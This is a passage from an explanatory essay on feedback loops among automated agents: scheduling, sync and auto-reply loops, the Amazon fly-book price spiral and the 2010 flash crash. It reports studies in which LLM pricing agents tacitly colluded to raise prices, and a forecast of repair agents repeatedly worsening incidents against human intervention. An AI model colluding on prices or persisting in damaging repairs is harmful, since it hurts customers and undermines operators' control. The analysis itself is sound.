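The formula assumes that every agent acts on the same reading. If the two purchasing agents took turns and could see each other's orders, one would order 40 ovens and the other would find nothing missing. If both had to update the same stock entry when ordering, a version check could force them to take turns. But purchase orders are often separate records, so the platform would detect no conflict, just as it detected none between Ana's and Ben's calendars. An agent that uses a language model may also correct a different fraction each time, which makes the swings irregular.

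Engineers have long worried about this kind of interference. In data centers, separate products limited the power use of single machines, groups of machines and whole buildings. *No "power" struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) warned that without coordination, such products would probably interfere with one another in "unpredictable (and potentially dangerous) ways."

### Acting on old readings

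Even a single agent can overcorrect if it relies on old readings. Suppose a purchasing agent counts only the ovens in the warehouse, and deliveries take three days. On Monday it finds 60 and orders 40. On Tuesday and Wednesday it still finds 60, so it orders 40 more each day. The deliveries arrive on Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and if nobody buys an oven that week, the warehouse ends up with 180.

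Old readings also reduce the total correction that several agents can safely make. If every reading is one round old, the formula becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − nk × e(t−1)

When n agents each correct a fraction k of the shortfall using readings one round old, the shortfall dies out only if nk is below 1. The limit is 2 with fresh readings and about 0.62 with readings two rounds old. Two agents that each correct half the shortfall would reach the target in one round with fresh readings. With readings one round old, the stock instead cycles through 60, 100, 140, 140, 100 and 60.

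Even a fresh reading can mislead an agent if the agent's own actions affected it. Liu and colleagues describe an autoscaler, a controller that starts more copies of a program when the existing ones are busy. The new copies used a lot of processor time while starting up. The autoscaler treated this as customer demand and started still more copies, until it reached the administrator's limit. Once they had finished starting, it slowly removed the extra copies.

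### Two scheduling agents

Meeting times can swing back and forth, as stock can. Suppose the wholesaler's scheduling agent manages Ana's weekly meeting with Ben, while the sales agent manages her meeting with a customer. Both meetings are at 10:00 on Thursday, and Ana's only other free hour that day is 11:00. When there is a clash, each agent moves the meeting it manages to the earliest free hour.

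Both agents check Ana's calendar at the same moment, see that 11:00 is free and move their meetings there. At the next check the meetings clash again, but now 10:00 is free, so both agents move them back. One meeting in each hour would suit everyone, but this never happens because the agents always move their meetings at the same time. If they check every 15 minutes, each meeting moves 96 times a day, and each move may send the guests another notice.

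The loop ends as soon as one agent acts late enough to see the other's change. If each round had a 50% chance of ending this way, only one loop in 32 would last more than five rounds. Agents with timers set to the same minute could keep acting at the same time for much longer.

Real scheduling products follow similar rules. According to Reclaim's *Managing Smart Meetings on your calendar*, Reclaim moves a meeting it manages when another event takes the same slot or when a required guest declines. Microsoft's Copilot can move a one-to-one meeting when the organizer accepts or schedules something else at that time. Neither company describes a loop with another vendor's scheduler, so the example above is hypothetical.

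Both products also have rules that could end such a loop early. Copilot stops managing a meeting after moving it five times. Microsoft says this is because the meeting might not be a priority, but the limit would also stop a loop with another agent. Version 1.0 of Reclaim's product locks a meeting in place when the user changes it directly in the calendar, which Reclaim says keeps the software from trying to "fight with you about it." If another vendor's agent uses Ana's login, Reclaim would probably treat that agent's change as Ana's and lock the meeting. That would end the loop but leave the meeting wherever the other agent had put it.

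If a user changes whether one of Reclaim's meetings shows as free or busy, Reclaim overwrites the change the next time it syncs the calendar. Suppose another vendor's agent marks internal meetings as free so that customers can book those hours, while Reclaim keeps marking them as busy. Because no setting satisfies both agents, it would alternate between free and busy for as long as both kept enforcing their rules.

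Agents are more likely to keep undoing each other's changes when they look for the best value instead of any acceptable one. Reclaim describes the background agents in version 2.0 as automations that "continuously optimize your calendar." If an agent accepts only the best time for a meeting, another agent with slightly different preferences will probably choose a different time. An agent that moves a meeting only when it clashes with something accepts many more of the times another agent might choose.

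### Operations agents as control systems

Formulas like the one for the ovens come from control theory, the study of machines that steer a system towards a target. Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that AI agents that repair software also work as automatic control systems, because their job is to take actions that keep a system healthy. Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, who has started a company on the premise that agents should deal with breakdowns first and call a person only when they can't fix the problem.

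Hochstein expects agents to fix many problems, but worries that in an incident too complex for them, they will try a repair that makes things worse and then keep trying. People who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. Hochstein can imagine "humans fighting the agents" as the failed repairs continue. In terms of the formula, each person who joins in is one more party correcting the same error, often using readings that the agents' latest repairs have made out of date.

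This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no case of it. The post also doesn't discuss agents from different vendors, where the danger would be greater because each vendor's agent could treat the effects of another's repair as a new fault. Tane recommends that agents hand unfamiliar problems to a person. That helps only if an agent recognizes that it can't handle the problem, and an agent that believes it is facing a new fault each time may never recognize this.

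Hochstein also expects more advanced models to be harder to predict, partly because of a talk in which OpenAI described unexpected agent behavior that led to security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Those incidents support the general point about unpredictability, but they don't show how often operations agents make a failure worse.

### Echo loops

Two systems can keep rewriting a record even when they agree on every value in it. This echo loop arises when each system keeps a copy of the record and treats the other's copying as a new change. Nylas, which sells calendar connections to developers, describes a program that writes a meeting to a calendar, receives the calendar's notice of that change, treats the notice as a new change, and writes the meeting again.

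Suppose the wholesaler links its customer database to NetSuite, a system for accounts and orders. A salesperson corrects Northgate's phone number in the database, and the linking software copies it to NetSuite. NetSuite lists its entry as recently modified, so the software copies the number back. That makes the database entry look recently modified, and the cycle starts again. Jitterbit describes this danger in its guide to linking Salesforce and NetSuite. In the guide's example schedule, each direction runs every 15 minutes, so without protection, one corrected phone number would cause 192 writes a day.

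The condition on acceptable values can't rule this out, because the software checks only whether the record has changed, not whether the value is right. APPSeCONNECT's *Two-Way Sync Strategy* explains that a new modification time can be enough to start another round. The repeated rewrites also update the last-modified field, so staff can no longer use it to find out when someone last made a real change.

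Echo loops can also spread to more and more records. Microsoft's *SQL Azure Data Sync*, an archived help page, gives an example with a million rows. In each cycle, people change 1% of the rows that are not yet looping. After one cycle, 10,000 rows are looping, and after two, 19,900. At that rate, about half of the rows would be looping after 69 cycles. Every value would still be correct, but the company would pay for the unnecessary traffic and its systems would slow down.

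In another of Microsoft's examples, one link connects databases A and B, another connects B and C, and a third connects C and A. Each link looks harmless by itself because no two links join the same pair of databases, but together they pass a change back to the database where it started. If three vendors each supplied one link, none of them would see the whole circle.

Sync software normally avoids copying its own changes back by recognizing them. Jitterbit's guide has the software mark each record it writes. Workato's *How to prevent infinite loops in bi-directional data syncs* recommends giving the software its own login and ignoring changes made under it. PostgreSQL's *Replication Progress Tracking* explains that the database system can store a row's origin for the same purpose. But when two vendors' tools link the same systems, each may recognize its own changes but treat the other's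 as new changes made by people.

Calendar tools provide direct evidence of this problem between vendors. OneCal's *I See Duplicate Events* lists a second sync system as a common reason for duplicates, even though OneCal marks its own copies of events and never copies them again. CalendarBridge's *How to Stop Duplicate Events When Syncing Calendars* (2026) describes two tools producing three, four or "an ever-growing number of copies." A likely explanation is that one tool copies a meeting to a second calendar, the other treats that copy as an original and copies it back, and the first then treats the returned copy as another new meeting.

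The same thing happens with customer databases. Cirrus Insight's *Why Am I Seeing Duplicate Events In My Calendar?* attributes most duplicates to another sync process running alongside its own and lists four products that may be responsible, including Ebsta and Yesware. All three companies sell sync tools, so they have a reason to blame someone else's product. UW–Madison's help page *Microsoft 365* is more independent but less certain. It reports that some users' events appeared up to thousands of times. Microsoft suspected another program, but nobody could reproduce the problem easily enough to confirm it.

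### Automatic replies

Programs that answer messages can trigger each other repeatedly without sharing a database. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard, describes the simplest case. An automatic responder answers a message. If the sender also has an automatic responder, it answers that reply, and the exchange continues.

In ticketing systems, such an exchange creates records. Salesforce's *How I Solved It* describes a company that automatically confirms each new support case by email. If the customer's system answers with a new email instead of a reply to the confirmation, Salesforce can't connect it to the existing case, so it opens another case and sends another confirmation, which the customer's system answers again. This can create hundreds or thousands of cases. Christina Nava, the administrator who describes the problem, gave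 support managers a switch that turns off the confirmations. They leave it off for 60 to 90 seconds, which is long enough to stop the loop because the other system has nothing left to answer.

Some steps in the loop can happen outside email. Zendesk warns that changes made by an app or through its API can also trigger an email to a customer, and that this email can lead to another change through another route. At the wholesaler, the support agent might answer a supplier's delivery notice. The supplier's agent might then update its own ticket, and that update might send a new notice, so a person reading the emails would see only part of the loop.

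Loops are easier to stop when both sides use the same vendor's software. When Zendesk recognizes the sender as another Zendesk account, it holds back its automatic notifications. For other senders, it relies mainly on general filters and an hourly limit. It accepts 20 emails an hour from one user, suspends the next 20 and rejects the rest. A loop with one email every four minutes stays below that limit and can add 360 messages a day. The limit also fails if the other system uses a new address for each message, as some do.

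Moore recommends that automatic replies carry a label that other programs can recognize, and that an out-of-office responder wait several days before sending the same reply to the same person again. An agent that uses a language model may word each answer differently, so a rule against repeating the same text might not stop it. Moore also warns of a worse case, known as "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which every message causes several more. If each message causes two more, the tenth round alone contains 1,024 messages.

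## When does a loop grow instead of repeating?

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. There were two new copies, one priced at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95.

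Eisen (2011), in *Algorithmic traders gone wild*, describes watching the page until the pattern became clear. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Applied to the first pair of prices, the two rules give these figures:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
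|---|---|---|
| First seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| profnath changes its price | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| bordeebook changes its price | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| profnath changes its price | $2,783,493 | $2,788,233 |
| bordeebook changes its price | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |

At the end of the second day, Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57, within a dollar of the last figure.

Each full round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The dearer copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Starting from $100, reaching that price takes

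n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.38 / 0.238 ≈ 52 rounds

At one round a day, that is seven and a half weeks. Nobody recorded when the loop began, but if the price started near $100 and the rules never changed, it began in late February. After nine rounds, the price would have been only about $850.

### Two sensible rules

Eisen's guesses about the sellers' reasons are plausible. He thought profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a little. Bordeebook's rule is stranger, since a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should expect few sales. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more positive feedback than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra to buy from it. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, and the 27% would cover that purchase and a profit.

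Either rule would have changed the price only once if the other seller's price had been fixed. If bordeebook had stayed at $100, profnath would have moved to $99.83 and stayed there. Together the two rules made the prices grow, even though profnath's rule always undercut bordeebook. Prices would have fallen only if profnath had undercut by more than 21%, because bordeebook multiplied profnath's price by 1.270589, and 1 / 1.270589 is about 0.787.

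On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. But the price soon rose again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported $237.19 on 23 April. *Amazon's $24m book* (Braverman, 2011) reported that on the same day bordeebook's copy was $977 and profnath's was no longer listed. The old rules would not have produced either figure exactly, so something else had changed too. Still, the new rise suggests that someone had corrected the price but left automatic pricing on.

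### Loop gain for prices

When each party multiplies the other's value by a fixed factor, the loop gain is the product of the factors. The table applies this to a price of $100.

| One seller's factor | The other's factor | Loop gain | Price after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | $1,078 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.988 | $88.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | $81.79 |

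All these gains are positive, so the price moves in one direction, whereas the two purchasing agents' negative gain made the stock swing around its target.

In a loop of three sellers, the gain per round is the product of all three pricing factors. Suppose the first seller charges 10% more than the second, the second 5% less than the third, and the third 3% less than the first. The gain is 1.10 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 1.014. The price doubles in about 51 rounds but barely changes over any two or three.

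Rules that use fixed amounts need separate treatment. If two sellers each undercut the other by one cent, the loop gain is exactly 1 because a change in one price passes through at full size, but the price still falls by two cents every round.

### A price war with floors

Suppose two web shops sell the same oven and each sets its price 1% below the other's. Shop A won't go below $70, and shop B won't go below $60. Starting from $100, shop A's price falls to $98.01 after one round, $96.06 after two and $71.06 after 17. The next cut would take it to $69.64, so it stops at $70. Shop B moves to $69.30 and stays there, since it is already 1% cheaper. The higher floor determines where both prices settle, and shop B never reaches its own limit. Without any floors, shop A's price would fall to $13.40 after 100 rounds.

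In online bookselling, feedback loops probably push prices down more often than up. A bookseller wrote in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, published by the antiquarian booksellers' association ILAB after the fly-book case, that most automated prices "take a rapid race to the bottom" and only some jump to absurd heights. This is one bookseller's impression, but it fits most sellers' incentive to undercut their rivals.

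*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measured the effect in a large e-commerce dataset. Firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage rivals to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a resetting strategy.

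If shop A jumped back to $100 whenever it reached its floor price, shop B would follow to $99 and both prices would start falling again, repeating the cycle indefinitely. The study found such cycles, but they were relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

### Floors, ceilings and speed today

Eisen observed that neither seller's program had a sanity check on its prices. Current tools usually have several. Amazon's free Automate Pricing tool requires a minimum price, while a maximum is optional. If a seller sets no maximum, the tool limits prices by itself, according to Amazon's page for sellers. Walmart's *Repricing during item setup* provides for a minimum and a maximum price for each item.

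The rules have changed less. Amazon's tool can still hold a price a chosen percentage above or below the Featured Offer, the offer Amazon displays most prominently. So sellers could still write rules much like those of 2011, within their limits.

Repricing software now reacts much faster. Repricer's *How Amazon Repricing Works* describes a commercial product that receives a notice from Amazon whenever one of the top 20 sellers of an item changes its price. The software immediately calculates a new price, checks it against the seller's minimum and maximum, and uploads changes every two minutes, which Repricer says is as fast as Amazon allows. If each seller took two minutes to respond, a round would take four minutes, and the 52 rounds from $100 to the fly book's peak would take about three and a half hours.

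Repricer only reprices items that have a minimum and maximum price. Amazon then checks the price itself and may deactivate the listing if the price looks like an error. This protects buyers even when a seller has chosen bad limits, somewhat as a stock exchange can halt trading when prices move too far.

A price ceiling on one seller is enough to stop a two-seller loop from growing. If profnath had restarted at $106.23 with a maximum of $200, it would have reached that maximum in the third round. Bordeebook's price would then have stopped at $254.12, even with no ceiling of its own. Both prices would still have been far above where they restarted, so a ceiling limits the damage but doesn't ensure a sensible price.

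### Programs that learn their prices

A program that learns from its results doesn't multiply by a fixed factor. It may learn that undercutting a rival starts a price war and that both sellers earn more if neither does it. An older study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested programs that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Without communicating, they consistently learned to charge more than competition would normally allow. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually raised them again.

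Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents in everyday language to maximize long-term profit and let them compete for 300 rounds. The instructions did not suggest avoiding price wars, and no agent knew that its competitor was a program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and later tests with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. To test the cause, the researchers reset a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage that recommended avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected prices.

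It is less certain whether this happens between different kinds of agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far prices rose above the competitive level in experiments with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
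| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Agents from different vendors would probably differ in their aims and data, so these results suggest that prices would rise less between them. A difference in model size alone did not limit price rises, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding competitors did not always limit them either, since three patient agents reached 36%. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their findings hold when firms use different kinds of pricing agent. Both sets of results can be right if differences weaken the effect without removing it, and most of the mismatched pairs did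 end above the competitive level.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up pricing near cost. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one unusually optimistic method had done so. With language models, the result depended on how the researchers had connected them to the market. Agents that read the raw price history and chose a price every round could keep prices high. When two competing agents instead received only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds, prices moved towards cost.

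In some mixed pairs, one agent set a high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent sometimes lowered its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. A company that knew only which model each vendor used could not have predicted this pattern.

These are experiments in simplified markets. Keppo and colleagues note that real pricing agents based on language models are too new to have produced much public data.

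### When the number of tasks grows

A loop can also multiply actions while every value in the records stays correct. Suppose the wholesaler's support agent gives the purchasing agent two tasks for every ticket about a late delivery, one to check the stock and one to ask the supplier for a date. After 55% of these tasks, the purchasing agent opens a new ticket to have the customer told about a change. The support agent treats that ticket as another late delivery, so each ticket leads to 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 new ones on average.

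After fifty rounds, the load has grown by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, so ten tickets have become about 1,170 in the latest round alone. At one round an hour, this takes just over two days. Neither agent looks reckless by itself. The purchasing agent's vendor, for example, would see it close nearly half its tasks without asking anyone for anything.

| New tickets per ticket | Tickets in round 50, per original | All tickets up to round 50, per original |
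|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | Almost none | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 1,281 |

Even a loop that dies out can be expensive. If each ticket leads to m new ones on average and m is below 1, each original ticket eventually results in a total of 1 / (1 − m) tickets, including itself. When m is 0.9, the company pays for 10 tickets to deal with one, and when m is 0.95, it pays for 20.

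The averages also hide a good deal of chance. Let q be the probability that the chain from one ticket eventually dies out. Each of the ticket's two tasks either produces no new ticket, with probability 0.45, or produces one whose own chain dies out, with probability 0.55q. If the tasks are independent,

q = (0.45 + 0.55q)²

The solution that applies here is about 0.67, so about two chains in three stop by themselves even though the average is above 1. You would therefore probably see nothing wrong in a trial with a single ticket. With ten tickets, the chance that every chain stops is about 2%.

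Growth can't continue forever, because agents and platforms have limited capacity. If the support agent can handle 200 tickets an hour, ten original tickets exceed that limit after 32 rounds. A backlog then builds up, and customers with new problems wait behind tickets that the agents created for each other. Limiting the values in each ticket would not help, because nothing is wrong with any single ticket.

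This example is hypothetical. The closest documented cases are the email loops in which automatic replies opened hundreds or thousands of support cases.

### Rivals on Amazon and agents in one company

The fly book case is direct evidence that two ordinary pricing rules can form a growing loop, but it is only an analogy for business agents. Profnath and bordeebook were rival sellers who could see each other's prices but changed only their own. A version check would have found no conflict, and each seller already owned its own price field.

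The wholesaler's agents serve one company and may write to the same field, which can make growth harder to trace. Suppose the sales agent adds a 27% margin to the figure in a quote's price field, and another vendor's agent then trims the result slightly to stay below a competitor. If the sales agent treats the trimmed figure as a new cost, it adds its margin to a price that already includes one. The quote grows about as fast as the fly book's price, and each save overwrites the figure it was calculated from. Eisen could work out the rules on Amazon because both prices stayed visible side by side.

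The research on high prices applies less well to shared business records than the arithmetic of loop gain does. Sellers that avoid price wars do so because both profit from high prices and each can see how the other responds. Two agents that raise the wholesaler's order quantities gain nothing from it and may not know about each other. The loop can still grow, because its gain doesn't depend on the agents' motives or knowledge.

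A purchase order commits the company to pay, while a listed price is only an offer, so nobody had to pay $23 million for a book. In the loop between the purchasing and web-shop agents, orders grow by 10% a round, so an order for 100 units grows to about 11,700 after fifty rounds.

But unlike the two booksellers, the wholesaler is the customer of both vendors and can change either agent's settings. In the ticket example, if the purchasing agent opened a new ticket after 45% of its tasks instead of 55%, the loop gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.9.

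## What does automated trading show about programs that react to shared data?

On financial exchanges, thousands of programs react to the same data within fractions of a second, whereas the book-price loop involved two sellers and one public page. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. This "flash crash" is probably the most closely studied case of programs disturbing each other through shared data. Like the book-price loop, it is only an analogy for business agents.

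Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their final report.

### Nine percent of the last minute

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A new sell order trades first with the highest offer to buy, so a large sell order can use up the highest offers and push the price down.

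The crash began in the order book for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on its shares. The report didn't name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

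Under this rule, the program sells more only when the market is busy and can presumably absorb more, which sounds cautious. At the average volume of the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, it would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to finish. On 6 May it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least the same size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

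| Time | Event | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts, and fast traders are among the first buyers | Falling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders trade nearly 140,000 contracts and cut their holdings by about 2,000 | Down about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts and add about 200 to their holdings | Down another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | At its low |
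| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | Steadies, then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes | Rising rapidly |

The fast traders, usually called high-frequency traders, buy and sell in huge numbers but hold few contracts for long. With too few other buyers, they began to pass contracts quickly among themselves. The regulators' economists called this "hot potato" volume. The selling program counted those trades like any others, and higher volume made it sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop as the origin of the crash.

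A simple formula shows when such a loop grows. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades within the same minute, counting the sale itself and every time somebody passes the contract on. If B is the volume that would have occurred anyway, the volume in minute t is

V(t) = B + 0.09m × V(t−1)

The loop gain is 0.09m. If nobody passes contracts on, m is 1 and volume settles about 10% above B. If m is 10, volume settles at ten times B, and if m is above about 11, volume keeps growing. Futures contracts are interchangeable, so nobody can trace how often a particular contract changed hands. But in the last 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

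But that burst can't explain much of the program's earlier selling. The program used data from the previous full minute, which could have included only part of the burst before the pause. Between 2:41 and 2:44, fast traders accounted for about a third of the volume, roughly their normal share. The loop may have worked more through a general surge in trading than through an unusual amount of back-and-forth trading among fast traders.

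### Ticket activity as a sign of urgency

The selling program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. Volume is a fair sign of this when other people trade for their own reasons, but here the program's own sales helped produce it. A business agent can make the same mistake with any count of recent activity.

Suppose the wholesaler's support agent treats a ticket as urgent if it has had at least four updates in the past hour, and posts a reminder on every urgent ticket. When a message or reminder arrives, the routing agent looks for someone less busy. It changes the team, changes the person responsible and records its reason, which makes three updates.

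Northgate asks once about a late oven. The message and the routing agent's three updates make four, so the support agent posts a reminder. The routing agent then reassigns the ticket, which brings the next hour's updates to four as well, and the cycle repeats. After 24 hours, the ticket has 96 updates, only one of them from the customer. A new person has also been put in charge every hour, so perhaps nobody has had enough time to find the oven.

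The support agent could avoid this by counting only the customer's messages. It would then find one message in the first hour and none afterwards. But it would need to know who made each update, which a shared login can hide.

### Fast traders that behaved as usual

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records identifying the accounts behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The 16 they classified as high-frequency traders were those that traded most often among the accounts that regularly bought and sold without building up large positions.

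These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. Both amounts were tiny compared with an order for 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who bought E-minis while selling the matching shares absorbed most of the difference, which spread the selling to the stock market.

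Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price. During the fall, this relationship was statistically much the same as on the earlier days for the fast traders, but it changed for the market makers. So the fast traders' programs apparently behaved as usual on 6 May, and someone checking each of them for odd behavior would have found little.

It is harder to say whether this normal behavior made the crash worse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that the fast traders didn't trigger the crash but did make it worse. The published version notes that they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further, but it doesn't claim that its comparison of holdings and prices shows that one caused the other.

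### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the regulators' figures support the second point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards.

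The first point is weaker than it looks because when a program bases its sales on the previous minute's volume, its share of trading shrinks as volume surges. If volume doubles within a minute, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. So a program can sell faster and faster and still account for a small share of sales. The sales during the recovery are a better objection, since they show that the same rule did not drive prices down once there were enough buyers.

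Nanex, a market data company, rejected the regulators' explanation. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the seller's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of offers to buy, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports that Nanex said Waddell & Reed's trades were not near the point where the crash began. The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May* reports that Hunsader also disputed the claim that the selling program had no price setting.

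Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who had the seller's own trading data, think a broken link between markets mattered more. Normally, traders who buy in one market and sell in another keep prices in line and give a seller access to buyers in other markets. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this link weakened just before the crash, so a seller in one market had to rely on the buyers there. At one point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than a fund tracking the same index. Yueshen regards the seller as a victim that lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through bad prices, and writes that the true cause is still not understood.

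US authorities later accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of using a program to place large sell orders without meaning to trade, which is known as spoofing (CFTC, 2015). Such orders make other traders think that many people want to sell. CFTC (2016) reported that Sarao admitted in a proposed settlement to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, the program's orders had made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book. The program cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began.

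Sarao broke the law, but that doesn't settle whether the orders caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond and considered it highly unlikely that they did. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and on the days the study sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no relationship with later prices. The researchers found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation, a large and badly executed sale in a nervous market. They couldn't rule out that some programs reacted to the distant orders, since nobody outside the trading firms knew how those programs worked. When Sarao received a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times wrote only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

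A volume loop is therefore plausible but not proven. The program's rule, the rise in volume and the speed of the sale are all consistent with one. It is uncertain how much of the price fall came from the loop and how much from a shortage of buyers on a bad day.

### What the pauses did

The exchange's five-second pause came from a control called Stop Logic. Some traders leave stop orders, which activate when the price reaches a set level. A falling price can therefore trigger sales that lower it further and trigger more sales. Stop Logic halted the E-mini when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

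The regulators and CME Group both credit the pause with giving buyers time to return, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in the index-tracking fund were increasingly delayed during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old data from new. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

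A different kind of pause did harm. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left while sell orders kept arriving. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

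CME's pause stopped all E-mini trading and let new offers accumulate, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open. A similar problem could occur at the wholesaler if the routing agent shut itself off after too many changes while the support agent kept sending it tickets.

### Controls on exchanges

Exchanges and brokers now use several automatic controls, some of which already existed in 2010.

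| Control | What it checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The size of an order and the customer's credit | A huge sale split into small orders |
| Price band | Whether a price is too far from recent ones | A fall in steps small enough for the band to follow |
| Halt | How far the price has moved | Rapid trading at ordinary prices |
| Self-trade block | Whether both orders belong to the same firm | Contracts passed between different firms |

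CME Group says that its credit controls, order size limits, price bands and Stop Logic all worked as designed on 6 May. The selling program sent its orders in small quantities, so a limit on the size of each order did not block them. A self-trade block would not have stopped the hot-potato trading, because it took place between separate firms. The trading halts that cover the whole US stock market were not triggered either.

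After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this with moving price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

On 24 August 2015, these controls paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, with some funds paused repeatedly. That many pauses can disrupt the links between markets, because traders can't sell one security against another that has stopped trading. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days, but the market still closed lower on all four. A halt can interrupt a feedback loop, but investors may still have real reasons to sell when trading resumes.

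It's hard to measure how much the controls help, since nobody can rerun the same day without them. They clearly limit some kinds of damage, such as trades at one cent. They have not ended sudden crashes, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that events like the October 2014 one in the US government debt market may be part of a "new normal".

### Exchanges and shared business records

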